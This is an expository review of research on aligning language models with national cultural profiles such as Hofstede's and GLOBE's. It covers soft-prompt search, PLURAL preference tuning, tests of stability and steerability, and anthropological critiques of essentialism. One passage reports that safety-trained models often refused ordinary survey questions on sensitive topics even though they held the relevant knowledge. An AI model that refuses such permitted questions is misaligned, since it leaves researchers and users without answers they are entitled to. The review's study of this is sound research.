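With only two people per model for each culture, this is weak evidence. Some distances are also impossible on Hofstede's usual scale of 0 to 100, where two profiles can be at most 245 apart. Both groups studying Bengali culture averaged more than 300. The formulas can easily produce scores far outside 0 to 100 when they are applied to only one or two people's answers.

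### Soft prompts: searching for the scores directly

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) trained a soft prompt to reduce a language model's distance from Hofstede's scores, leaving the model itself unchanged. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, ten in this study, which are placed before the model's instructions and need not correspond to any words. A developer could store one soft prompt for each country and insert the appropriate one, but a user who managed to see it would find only numbers.

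Developers usually tune such numbers by following a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each number would affect the error. There is no usable gradient here because the error can be calculated only after the model has answered the whole questionnaire, and each answer is a whole number from 1 to 5. A tiny change in the soft prompt usually changes no answers, but a slightly larger one can turn a 2 into a 3.

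Masoud and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, which needs only the final error:

1. Start with seven candidate prompts, based on the vectors for words such as "China", "culture" and "collectivistic".
2. Have the model answer the questionnaire with each candidate, compute the six scores, and average the gaps between them and the country's published scores.
3. Make a variant of each candidate by moving it towards the best one so far and adding the difference between two other candidates.
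4. Mix the variant's numbers with the original's, test the result, and keep whichever has the smaller error.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

Suppose one number in a candidate is 0.005, the best candidate has 0.015 in the same position, and two others have 0.010 and 0.012. With the study's mutation rate of 0.9, the new number is 0.005 + 0.9 × (0.015 − 0.005 + 0.010 − 0.012) = 0.0122. The search took an average of about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

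The team compared soft prompts with two kinds of ordinary prompt. One told the model to answer as a person from the country. The other added two written examples, such as a sentence saying that Saudis make decisions with the family's interests in mind. Besides the Hofstede error, the researchers measured how far the model was from the country's results in the World Values Survey, which the search had not used. These are some of the results:

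| Model and country | Hofstede error, persona → soft prompt | World Values Survey error, persona → soft prompt | World Values Survey error, written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, United States | 21.94 → 2.86 | 4.68 → 3.74 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Saudi Arabia | 37.13 → 7.74 | 7.52 → 6.01 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, China | 27.90 → 13.55 | 6.25 → 6.23 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, India | 11.55 → 15.72 | 9.71 → 3.08 | 5.75 |

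Soft prompts reduced the Hofstede error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. This shows the search works, but the team trained and tested on the same questions. On the World Values Survey, the two written examples did better than the soft prompt in 9 of 16 combinations. A developer could write those examples in a few minutes, and users could read and dispute them.

Some of the starting errors are also suspicious. With written examples, the unrelated models Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 1.5B had the same Hofstede error to within 0.01 for all four countries. Both probably failed to give usable answers. The researchers counted every unclear reply as a 3, and if every answer is a 3, the model's scores are just the constants. Part of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to answer the questions at all.

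Masoud and colleagues also had three LLM judges choose the more culturally appropriate of two answers, one generated with the soft prompt and one without. The judges usually preferred the answer generated with it. But in a separate test of 15 settings for China, where a judge score of 50 out of 100 means no preference, the setting with the lowest Hofstede error (12.49) scored only 10, while the others scored between 62 and 80. This is a single case, but it shows that a prompt can come closest to a country's scores and still make the answers much worse.

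The sample answers suggest a similar problem. When the researchers asked a model with the Saudi prompt who it was, it answered that it came from Mecca and was descended from the Prophet Muhammad, which is true of few Saudis and unrelated to the 24 questions. When they asked whether it preferred restraint or indulgence, the American version chose restraint and the Chinese version indulgence, the opposite of Hofstede's scores.

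### PLURAL: survey answers become pairs of advice

Preference tuning needs pairs of answers, and no one had collected enough of them from people around the world. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead creates pairs from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

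For each person and question group, a language model received the person's answers and background and wrote five triplets, each containing a request for advice, an answer that fits the person's values and an answer that conflicts with them. A second step expanded both answers into chatbot-style replies. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets in total, although five for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000.

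One triplet is based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties. The user works in a factory that has had two accidents in a month and asks whether to join an unofficial strike. The preferred answer advises against it and suggests reporting the danger to the authorities. The other answer says that workers who stand together can force the company to act. Both are persuasive, so a model can't learn to choose between them based on writing quality.

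To check that the triplets still reflected national differences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% using the triplets, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is better evidence for national differences than the small share of variance that country explains in any one question, because many answers that are each weakly related to nationality can identify it when combined. But identifying someone as Indian from 41 groups of answers is easier than predicting an Indian's answer to a new question.

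Agarwal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They trained separate versions for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using 17,000 to 19,000 triplets for each.

### How the error hides a model's behaviour

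The team tested the models on LLM-GLOBE's 900 open-ended dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. For each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, the team averaged 100 scores and compared the average with the country's GLOBE score. The mean absolute error is the average size of the nine gaps, in either direction.

The next table works this out for two models on three dimensions, using invented scores.

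| Dimension | Country | Model A | Gap | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assertiveness | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Future orientation | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | | **0.7** | | **0.7** |

The models have the same error, but Model A is more deferential and less assertive than the country's score indicates, while Model B is more rebellious and assertive. If the junior engineer asked whether to correct the manager, Model A would be more likely to recommend waiting and Model B to recommend speaking up.

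A model can have zero error and still give inconsistent advice. If it scores 1 on half the power distance dilemmas and 5 on the other half, its average of 3.0 would match the country's score, but it would give some users very egalitarian advice and others fairly deferential advice.

Tuning reduced the error for all five countries. The reductions ranged from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. The survey answers contributed much of the improvement. When the team trained an Indian version on 5,000 triplets based on invented Indian characters instead of real respondents, the error fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of PLURAL triplets. The method worked less well on two Qwen models tuned for Brazil, whose error fell by 6.7% and 6.0%.

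### Which GLOBE scores PLURAL used

Agarwal and colleagues do not say which GLOBE scores they compared the models with, but their figures show that they used the values scores rather than the practices scores. They report that the five countries' profiles are 0.494 points apart on average. The values scores give exactly that figure, while the practices scores give about 0.41.

This fits the training data, since the survey questions the team kept are also about how things should be. The team therefore scored the Malaysian version against managers' wish for less hierarchy, not the high power distance in Hofstede's index.

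### Why scores in the prompt did not help

Agarwal and colleagues also put the country's nine GLOBE scores, with definitions, into the prompt of the untuned model. This often did no better than a prompt without any cultural information, even though the prompt contained the same numbers that the test used. Naming only the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Luther and Brown tested larger models and also found only a modest average benefit from naming a country.

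The numbers may be hard to turn into advice. A power distance values score of 2.6 looks low, but every society scores low on this measure, so the model would need to know the other countries' scores to interpret it. Written descriptions may work better. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, put a country's average answers to several World Values Survey questions into words. Prompts with these descriptions brought three small models closer to the country's survey results than prompts that only named the country.

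### The tuned models resemble one another

After preference tuning, the five national versions of Llama were 0.089 points apart on average, compared with 0.494 for the countries themselves, so they kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred answers without comparing them with others, kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The triplets therefore contain more information about national differences than preference tuning preserved.

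Even after the fall in error, the Indian version was 0.943 points from India's profile. On GLOBE's values scores, Brazil is the least similar to India of the other four countries, and it is only about 0.5 points away. The real profile of any of those four countries would therefore match India's better than the model trained on Indian data does.

Most of the original model's error was therefore probably common to all five countries, and much of the training may have moved every version in the same direction. Scoring the Indian version against Japan's profile, and the Japanese version against India's, would show how much of the improvement is specific to each country.

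### Gender egalitarianism barely moved

The tuned models improved on seven of the nine dimensions, but got worse on humane orientation and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's existing safety training resists answers that treat men and women unequally. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, for example, the triplets include an argument for that position.

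The explanation is plausible, because language models tend to score far higher on this dimension than GLOBE's managers did. But questions about gender may make up too little of the training data to have much effect. Training one version only on those questions would help distinguish between the two explanations. A lower error would not show whether a model should match an unequal norm.

### What the human evaluators judged

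Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through an online platform. Participants saw ten dilemmas and chose which of two answers to each was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Of the participants, 104 compared the PLURAL model with the original Llama. The other 72, in India and Brazil, compared the PLURAL model with a model trained on Community Alignment, a set of preferences collected from people in five countries.

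| PLURAL model preferred over | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% (not significant) | – | 57% (not significant) |

The result for India and Japan is encouraging because it doesn't depend on GLOBE's scores or an LLM judge. But it probably overstates the difference users would notice. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, and the evaluators in India and Brazil were mostly men under 30.

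The evaluators were also judging what is typical, and a stereotype can seem more typical than a realistic answer. One Indian evaluator called a suggestion to keep a family in touch through a WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian". A Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan values harmony and unity but that individual expression mattered more to them personally. The team also asked which answer matched the evaluators' own values, a more useful question for someone who wants advice, but left those results out because the sample was too small to represent a country.

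### Training in one direction makes other directions harder

If a country's average is only a starting point, the model must still be able to follow a user who differs from it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training weakens this ability. They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension. For every dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They then tested the copies on new dilemmas, including ones about work and family, which they had left out of the training.

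The models soon chose the trained side almost every time. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. This happened with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and with both supervised fine-tuning and preference-based methods. The models failed mainly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction, not because they refused to follow it. Extra training on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the new default.

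Part of the reason is that preference-based training can turn a small difference in reward into a near-certain choice. In the idealised case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, its probability becomes 52.5% when β is 1, 73% when β is 10, and 99.3% when β is 50. A model could thus almost always give the advice that a slight national majority prefers.

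An engineer in Kuala Lumpur might tell a chatbot that people in the office correct one another freely. A model trained heavily towards deference might still advise the engineer to wait, because it can no longer identify which advice fits that description. PLURAL's national versions are probably less affected, since their training data come from 100 people who often disagree, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained each copy on one side only. Nobody has yet run the same test on PLURAL's versions.

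Dimensions can also be hard to change separately. Dang and colleagues shifted models along two World Values Survey axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They added a vector to the model's internal activations while it was running, which requires no retraining. Moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other, much as the two are correlated among people. A developer might therefore fail to make a model more secular without making it more individualistic, or to match all six of Hofstede's scores at once.

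### Workplace assistants and organisational profiles

A company could do for its own culture what PLURAL does for countries, for instance by training an assistant towards the company's scores on Hofstede's six organisational dimensions. There seems to be no published example, and the closest work concerns a firm's values in general.

*Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (Broestl, Lange and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms should choose their assistants' outlook deliberately, because otherwise the developer's data and training determine it. The paper describes three strategies but does not test them. A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's mission, an adversarial one challenges it, and a diverse one brings in the views of other people affected by a decision. A firm could make an assistant supportive by tuning it on company documents and guidelines.

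They warn that a supportive assistant may reinforce bad goals, such as speed at the expense of users' safety. In a firm with that goal, it might advise the junior engineer to let the wrong figure pass so the meeting can finish on time. An adversarial assistant would be more likely to ask what happens if nobody corrects the figure. Training towards an organisational profile would carry the same risk as a supportive strategy, since the profile describes how the firm already works.

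## From 2025: researchers test whether a model has a stable cultural profile

Moving a model towards Malaysia's scores makes sense only if the model has scores of its own that do not depend on how someone asks the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind survey-based studies of cultural alignment, such as the one by Masoud and colleagues. They tested each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

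- Stability: a model's answers stay the same when only the format of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view.

### Stability: the same question in another format

The simplest test used 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys. One question was how important religion is in the respondent's life. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and the other version reversed the numbers. The researchers also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option.

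All five models changed some of their answers. Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, 0.114. A model that replies "1" to both versions of the religion question moves from one end of the scale to the other. Doing so on 21 of the 180 questions, always in the same direction, would move its average by 21 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.117.

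A second test looked at hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into contrasting pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's dimensions. The models then rated the letters under different conditions. The table shows how far their preferences shifted, and asterisks mark statistically significant shifts (p < 0.05).

| Dimension | Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 4, 5 or 6 answer options | Acting as manager, applicant or career coach | Explaining the choice first or not |
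|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term orientation | 0.05 | 0.07* | 0.37* | 0.77* |
| Indulgence | 0.17* | 0.09* | 0.06 | 0.49* |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.10* | 0.04* | 0.34* | 0.30 |
| Masculinity | 0.08* | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28* |
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.07* | 0.29* | 0.18 |
| Power distance | 0.03 | 0.05* | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The asterisks are a better guide than the sizes of the values. The published formula for the two-way comparisons multiplies each condition's average by its share of the answers before subtracting. If two conditions both average 0.5 but supply 80% and 20% of the answers, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, although the average has not shifted. This weighting may be why some large values are not significant.

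Power distance, the dimension closest to the junior engineer's problem, was the steadiest. Khan and colleagues chose three roles they thought should not affect anyone's view of a cover letter, but a manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things, so differences in the role column don't necessarily show an unstable profile. Reversing the answer options is a cleaner test, because it gives nobody a reason to change their mind about religion.

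*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that helps explain such results. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement tend to reject its opposite, so their answers to opposing statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

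Hofstede's formulas give some protection against this, because a uniform preference for high numbers cancels out. But if a model answered every question with the same number, its scores would just be the formulas' constants, and it could be mistaken for a moderate culture.

### Extrapolability: whether a few scores predict the rest

Extrapolability matters most for anyone who uses cultural dimensions as an alignment target. A developer can check a model on the 24 culture questions of VSM 2013, but users will ask it thousands of other questions. Matching Malaysia's six scores is useful only if it predicts how the model will answer those questions.

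Khan and colleagues had the models answer the questionnaire as people from 65 countries, 13 per model. They grouped countries with similar scores, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller combination of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. They did the same with the human scores.

For both people and models, groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. For example, someone who knew only France's individualism score or only its power distance score could easily put it in the wrong group. Its individualism score of 74 is much closer to Denmark's 89 than to Malaysia's 27, but its power distance score of 68 is closer to Malaysia's 100 than to Denmark's 18.

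Agreement became high once the groupings used most of the dimensions, partly because five dimensions already contain most of the information in a six-dimension grouping. Indulgence strengthened the groupings most in the human data, whereas uncertainty avoidance did so in the models' answers. Even if a model reproduced several scores, its dimensions might therefore not be related to each other in the way that countries' dimensions are.

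Hofstede's six dimensions predict one another poorly, which is not a flaw, because researchers look for dimensions that vary separately. A scale that the other five could predict would add nothing. But this means a developer can't match two scores and expect the other four to follow.

But a dimension should also predict answers to other questions on the same subject and ideally behaviour. Hofstede offered hundreds of correlations with outside data as evidence that his country scores did this. The evidence for models is much weaker. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' measured values correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of the corresponding actions, and another in which the correlation with choices in a donation task was below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance. In a third study, STONIC, models' answers to a questionnaire on Shalom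 Schwartz's theory of basic values had a median correlation of 0.04 with what they wrote about concrete situations. A low power distance score is therefore poor evidence that a model would advise the engineer to speak up.

Khan and colleagues tested whether countries fall into the same groups, which differs slightly from the assumption they had stated. A more direct test would train a model on five dimensions and measure the sixth. The soft prompts described earlier come close to this, since they brought models much nearer to Hofstede's scores but often did worse on the World Values Survey than two written examples did.

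### Steerability: telling a model which country to represent

Khan and colleagues tested cultural prompting by comparing models' answers with those from 15 countries on the same 180 questions. Their first prompt told the model to imagine being from a country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. For the second, they used software that searched for a better prompt and added examples of real answers.

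They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries, which gave 6.14 for the first prompt and 1.94 for the second. By this measure, a typical foreign country's answers are closer to Nigerians' answers than a model's answers are when it is told to be Nigerian.

A rough calculation helps interpret these ratios. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two of them typically differ by 0.114 × √2 = 0.16 on a question. If one real Nigerian's answers typically lie 0.30 from the Nigerian average, that person's ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.16, or about 1.9. It is above 1 because individuals usually differ more from an average than two averages differ from each other. The second prompt therefore did about as well as one citizen might. Choosing among the four options at random would give a ratio of about 2.3, so the first prompt's 6.14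 is worse than guessing, which points to a more basic failure than imitating the wrong country.

The temperature setting may have contributed. Khan and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time, so the model can't reproduce the range of answers a divided population gives. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that always taking the most probable answer gives inaccurate estimates of both a model's average alignment and the spread of its answers.

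### What changes with the language

Users rarely tell a chatbot where they come from, so Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, named no country in their prompts. They wrote to six models in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and asked them to imagine how a number of random people, for example ten, would reply to a question on a topic. An LLM judge classified the replies as for or against, and the researchers compared the proportions with World Values Survey data.

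They also measured each model's self-consistency, the correlation between its answers when they asked it about the same topics again. Repeated samples of real respondents gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models scored lower. Self-consistency predicted cultural alignment better than language ability did. A model whose self-consistency was 0.1 higher had an alignment score about 0.06 higher, and the best models scored around 0.4 on alignment. Greater ability in a language went with better alignment in all four languages for Google's Gemma models, but only in English for OpenAI's. In Dutch, OpenAI's more capable models were less aligned.

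The link with consistency is partly arithmetic, because if a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.36, they generally can't correlate with anything else at more than √0.36 = 0.6. But consistency doesn't determine which culture a model resembles. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, while in Portuguese none were.

Writing in the local language can even hide differences between countries. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models on survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa. When asked in English about 14 Arabic-speaking countries, the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 46.5% of the questions. In Arabic, the figure rose to 66.5%. The models gave nearly identical answers for Iraq and Sudan, although the human surveys show considerable differences between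 them.

The researchers searched three of the models for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. The strongest Arabic feature responded to nearly every Arabic prompt, whichever country it named, while the features for individual countries were weak. The prompt's language seems to have outweighed the country's name.

Hofstede merged seven Arab countries into one region because his samples were too small. A developer who checked an Arabic chatbot against that region's single score would not notice that it treated Iraqis and Sudanese alike. PLURAL's preference tuning also reduced the differences between countries, though the cause there was training rather than language.

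In an earlier study using Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and colleagues found that changing the language often changed the answers more than changing the model did. Two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, chose the individualist option in some situations and the collectivist one in others. Their average would look moderate, although they seldom gave moderate answers.

### How post-training reduces steerability

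Khan and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not tell whether poor steerability came from the prompts or from the models' training. Dierking and colleagues could, because they tested the same model before, during and after training it towards one end of a Hofstede dimension. They instructed the model to answer new multiple-choice questions towards each end, and counted a question as a success only if it followed both instructions. A model that always chose the trained answer would therefore score zero. Llama 3.1 scored 88% before this training, 27% after 48 training steps and 0.9% by the end.

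Llama's ability to identify the matching answer fell from 76% to 11%. Extra training on that task brought both abilities back to over 90%, which suggests that the first training had made the other point of view hard to reach but had not erased it.

Zahraei and colleagues describe a different obstacle. Safety-trained models often refused to answer 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probability it gave to each option. These probabilities matched the survey results slightly better (an accuracy score of 0.718 out of 1) than the answers the models gave freely (0.690). Models refused less often and were more accurate when asked how an average person from the country would respond than when told to be that person.

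Rewording a prompt may therefore help if a model can identify the answer that matches the prompt but doesn't give it. It will probably do little if the model can no longer identify that answer.

### Do open questions and newer models do better?

Some researchers blame the format of the tests for much of this instability. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) used questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's framework and found stronger cultural alignment when models did not have to choose from a list. They also confirmed that reordering the options can change the answers.

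Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it answered forced-choice questions. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one. This shows that the ranking depends on the format, though the first result still matters because an AI system that has to allocate scarce help can't always choose "no preference".

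Dierking and colleagues' results also support the objection. Late in training, Llama 3.1 chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, even when they told it to take the other side. When it answered the same questions in its own words, it still leaned towards the side they asked for, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement. Multiple-choice tests can therefore greatly exaggerate how much steerability a model has lost, though training also made the model less steerable in open answers.

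Open questions don't solve the problem, however. Rystrøm and colleagues used them and still found low self-consistency. Open questions also make measurement harder, because a model may refuse to take sides. CDEval, the paper that introduced the dilemmas Dierking and colleagues used, checked six of GPT-4's open answers and found that five were balanced.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value questions to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated answers to the variation between rewordings, and divided the sum by the variation between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which means that the model's own answers varied more than answers differed between models. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only one. But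 Claude changed its answer on the acceptability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, mostly by small amounts.

The 42% depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad combined the two kinds of noise. Suppose the variation is 0.3 between repeats, 0.6 between rewordings and 0.75 between models. Adding the first two gives 0.9, and 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, a failure. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.67, and 0.67 ÷ 0.75 = 0.89, a pass. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as the more cautious option.

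GYROval provides the best evidence for stability. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 dilemmas on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative. The models' rankings always agreed better than chance across subjects, roles, languages and temperatures. For the 11 models also tested in Russian, the English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 on the obedient-emancipative dimension and 0.79 on the sacred-secular dimension.

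Part of this stability may come from the order of the answer options, which never changed. Among the dilemmas the researchers could classify, the secular or emancipative option came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that simply preferred the second option would keep a high rank under every condition. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are lost.

An alignment target needs stable scores as well as a stable ranking, because developers compare a model's score with a country's. The models' scores shifted with the task. On average, they chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67% when giving advice and 57% when acting for the user. That range of more than 20 points is wider than the 15 points that Luther and Brown allow for strong alignment. A model could therefore approve of a colleague who had corrected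 the manager, advise the engineer less firmly to do the same, and leave the figure uncorrected if the engineer asked it to write the follow-up email.

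## From 2025: the charge of essentialism is brought against cultural alignment

A model with stable scores could still embody a mistaken idea of culture. In 2025, several position papers applied the anthropologists' objections to AI research. They mostly criticise benchmarks and datasets, and treat Hofstede's and GLOBE's dimensions as examples of a wider essentialism.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

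AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, looked for six faults in about 20 benchmarks:

- relying on sources such as Reddit, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators speak for a whole group
- reducing moral questions to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
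- removing the context of a situation

They find the second fault in six benchmarks, including LLM-GLOBE and CDEval. Like Gupta and Ferguson, they argue that borders result from politics, colonisation and migration, and don't mark where one culture ends. SeaExam, for instance, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

Karinshak and colleagues compared only American and Chinese models in LLM-GLOBE, so the critics are wrong to say that it conflates language with culture, for example by treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Their general charge is fair, though, because LLM-GLOBE has a single human profile for China, taken from middle managers, which would look the same however much managers in Shanghai and farmers in Yunnan disagreed.

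AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as "one layer among many". They want social scientists to help lead every stage of a benchmark's design, and annotators to record disagreements instead of settling them by vote. They also suggest comparing how people use a concept such as authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. If Malaysians accepted the authority of judges but rejected that of their managers, a single power distance score would hide the difference.

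### Knowledge of a culture or knowledge of its reputation

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture and language models and found that 36% used nationality to define cultures. It also found that 28% of the papers admitted their categories were too coarse to capture differences within groups. Zhou and colleagues think the field lacks a theory of culture, and they borrow one from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society.

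Their main example is the word "pop". An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda" is probably from the Midwest. The statement "Midwesterners say pop" is instead evidence of what people believe about Midwesterners. A model can therefore learn only stereotypes, some of them true, from datasets that collect such statements from the internet. These statements leave out habits that nobody remarks on, and people can keep repeating them after they stop being true. People still associate Pittsburgh with an industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care and higher education.

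This argument applies less to surveys, because respondents usually report their own views. But VSM 2013's question on fear of the boss and GLOBE's practices questions are about other people, so the answers record what respondents say about a group, even if it is their own. These answers may be better evidence of a country's reputation among its own people than of how an engineer there would behave.

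Zhou and colleagues also describe a conflict between adapting a model to different cultures and avoiding stereotypes. They propose localisation, which means choosing a particular application and audience and finding out which differences matter there. For a health chatbot, patients' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. Mwesigwa (2025), who discusses Hofstede's dimensions directly in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, similarly suggests replacing the question "what is culture?" with "when is culture?" For instance, the junior engineer's nationality might matter when the manager is in the room but hardly at all in a message to a friend on the team.

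### Thick description in place of scores

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the term "thick description" for an account of an action that includes what it means to the people involved. His best-known example, borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement, but only the wink is meant as a message.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on visibly outmatched birds. The bets expressed loyalty and saved face, but they look irrational to anyone who assumes the aim was to win money. Researchers who surveyed the bets and counted them as a taste for risk would have recorded the behaviour correctly but misunderstood the reasons for it.

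Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want language models to produce "thick outputs", answers that reflect such meanings. They set three conditions for cultural alignment: the model must represent a limited, clearly defined cultural context, it must be able to give answers with several layers of meaning, and each answer must fit the context and intention of the user's prompt. They conclude from the third condition that alignment exists only in individual interactions, so a model as a whole can't be culturally aligned. A model that scores 90% on a cultural test may still give answers that don't fit a user's context or intention.

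In the engineer's meeting, silence could likewise mean respect, fear or a plan to speak to the manager later, and a chatbot could only learn which from the conversation. However, Orlowski and colleagues don't show what a thick output would look like, and their third condition depends heavily on the user. If the user types only one line, the model has very little to interpret unless it asks a question.

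### Which uses of the scores the objections reach

Measuring whether a model's answers are closer to the American or the Malaysian average assumes little about culture, because Malaysians don't have to agree with each other for their answers to have an average. Researchers move closer to essentialism when they call any distance from a country's average "misalignment", because a model that answers like a large minority of Malaysians then counts as less Malaysian than one that matches the average.

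Cultural prompting relies on a stronger assumption, that one persona can represent a country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that models with a generic cultural persona came closer to some demographic subgroups than to others, so using such a persona implicitly favors some subgroups. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared ten models with people in ten countries and found that even models that matched the human consensus exaggerated how much people agreed.

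A chatbot's claim about what "people like you" value assumes that the user belongs to the group and resembles its average. Training towards a national profile builds that assumption into the model, where the user can't see it.

Researchers who use averages can reply that nobody has to apply them to individuals. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly describes value surveys and personas as "partial windows" that are still useful. This is a good defence of using averages for measurement, but a weak defence of using them to give advice, because advice always goes to an individual.

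### The Western default

Leaving culture out of the prompt doesn't make a model neutral. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one situation, similar to the engineer's problem, a colleague in Thailand presents a project plan with several errors, and the expected advice is to point them out indirectly.

When the prompt named no country, the models gave the expected advice 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States changed the models' internal activity less than naming any other country, which suggests that the United States was already their default.

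This is strong evidence that ignoring nationality favours some users over others, but weaker evidence for Hofstede's or GLOBE's scores. Where the situation involved a value, such as avoiding offence, Arif and colleagues also tried stating the value without the country, but overall this worked no better than naming the country alone. Stating both the country and the specific custom worked far better, producing the expected advice in 93% to 96% of answers. A developer would probably help Thai users more by telling the model that people in Thailand avoid criticising colleagues directly than by giving it a power distance score.

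The test also assumes part of what the critics dispute. Its expected answers come from the Cultural Atlas, a website with a profile of each country, so an answer that fits a Thai person who would rather hear criticism openly is marked wrong.

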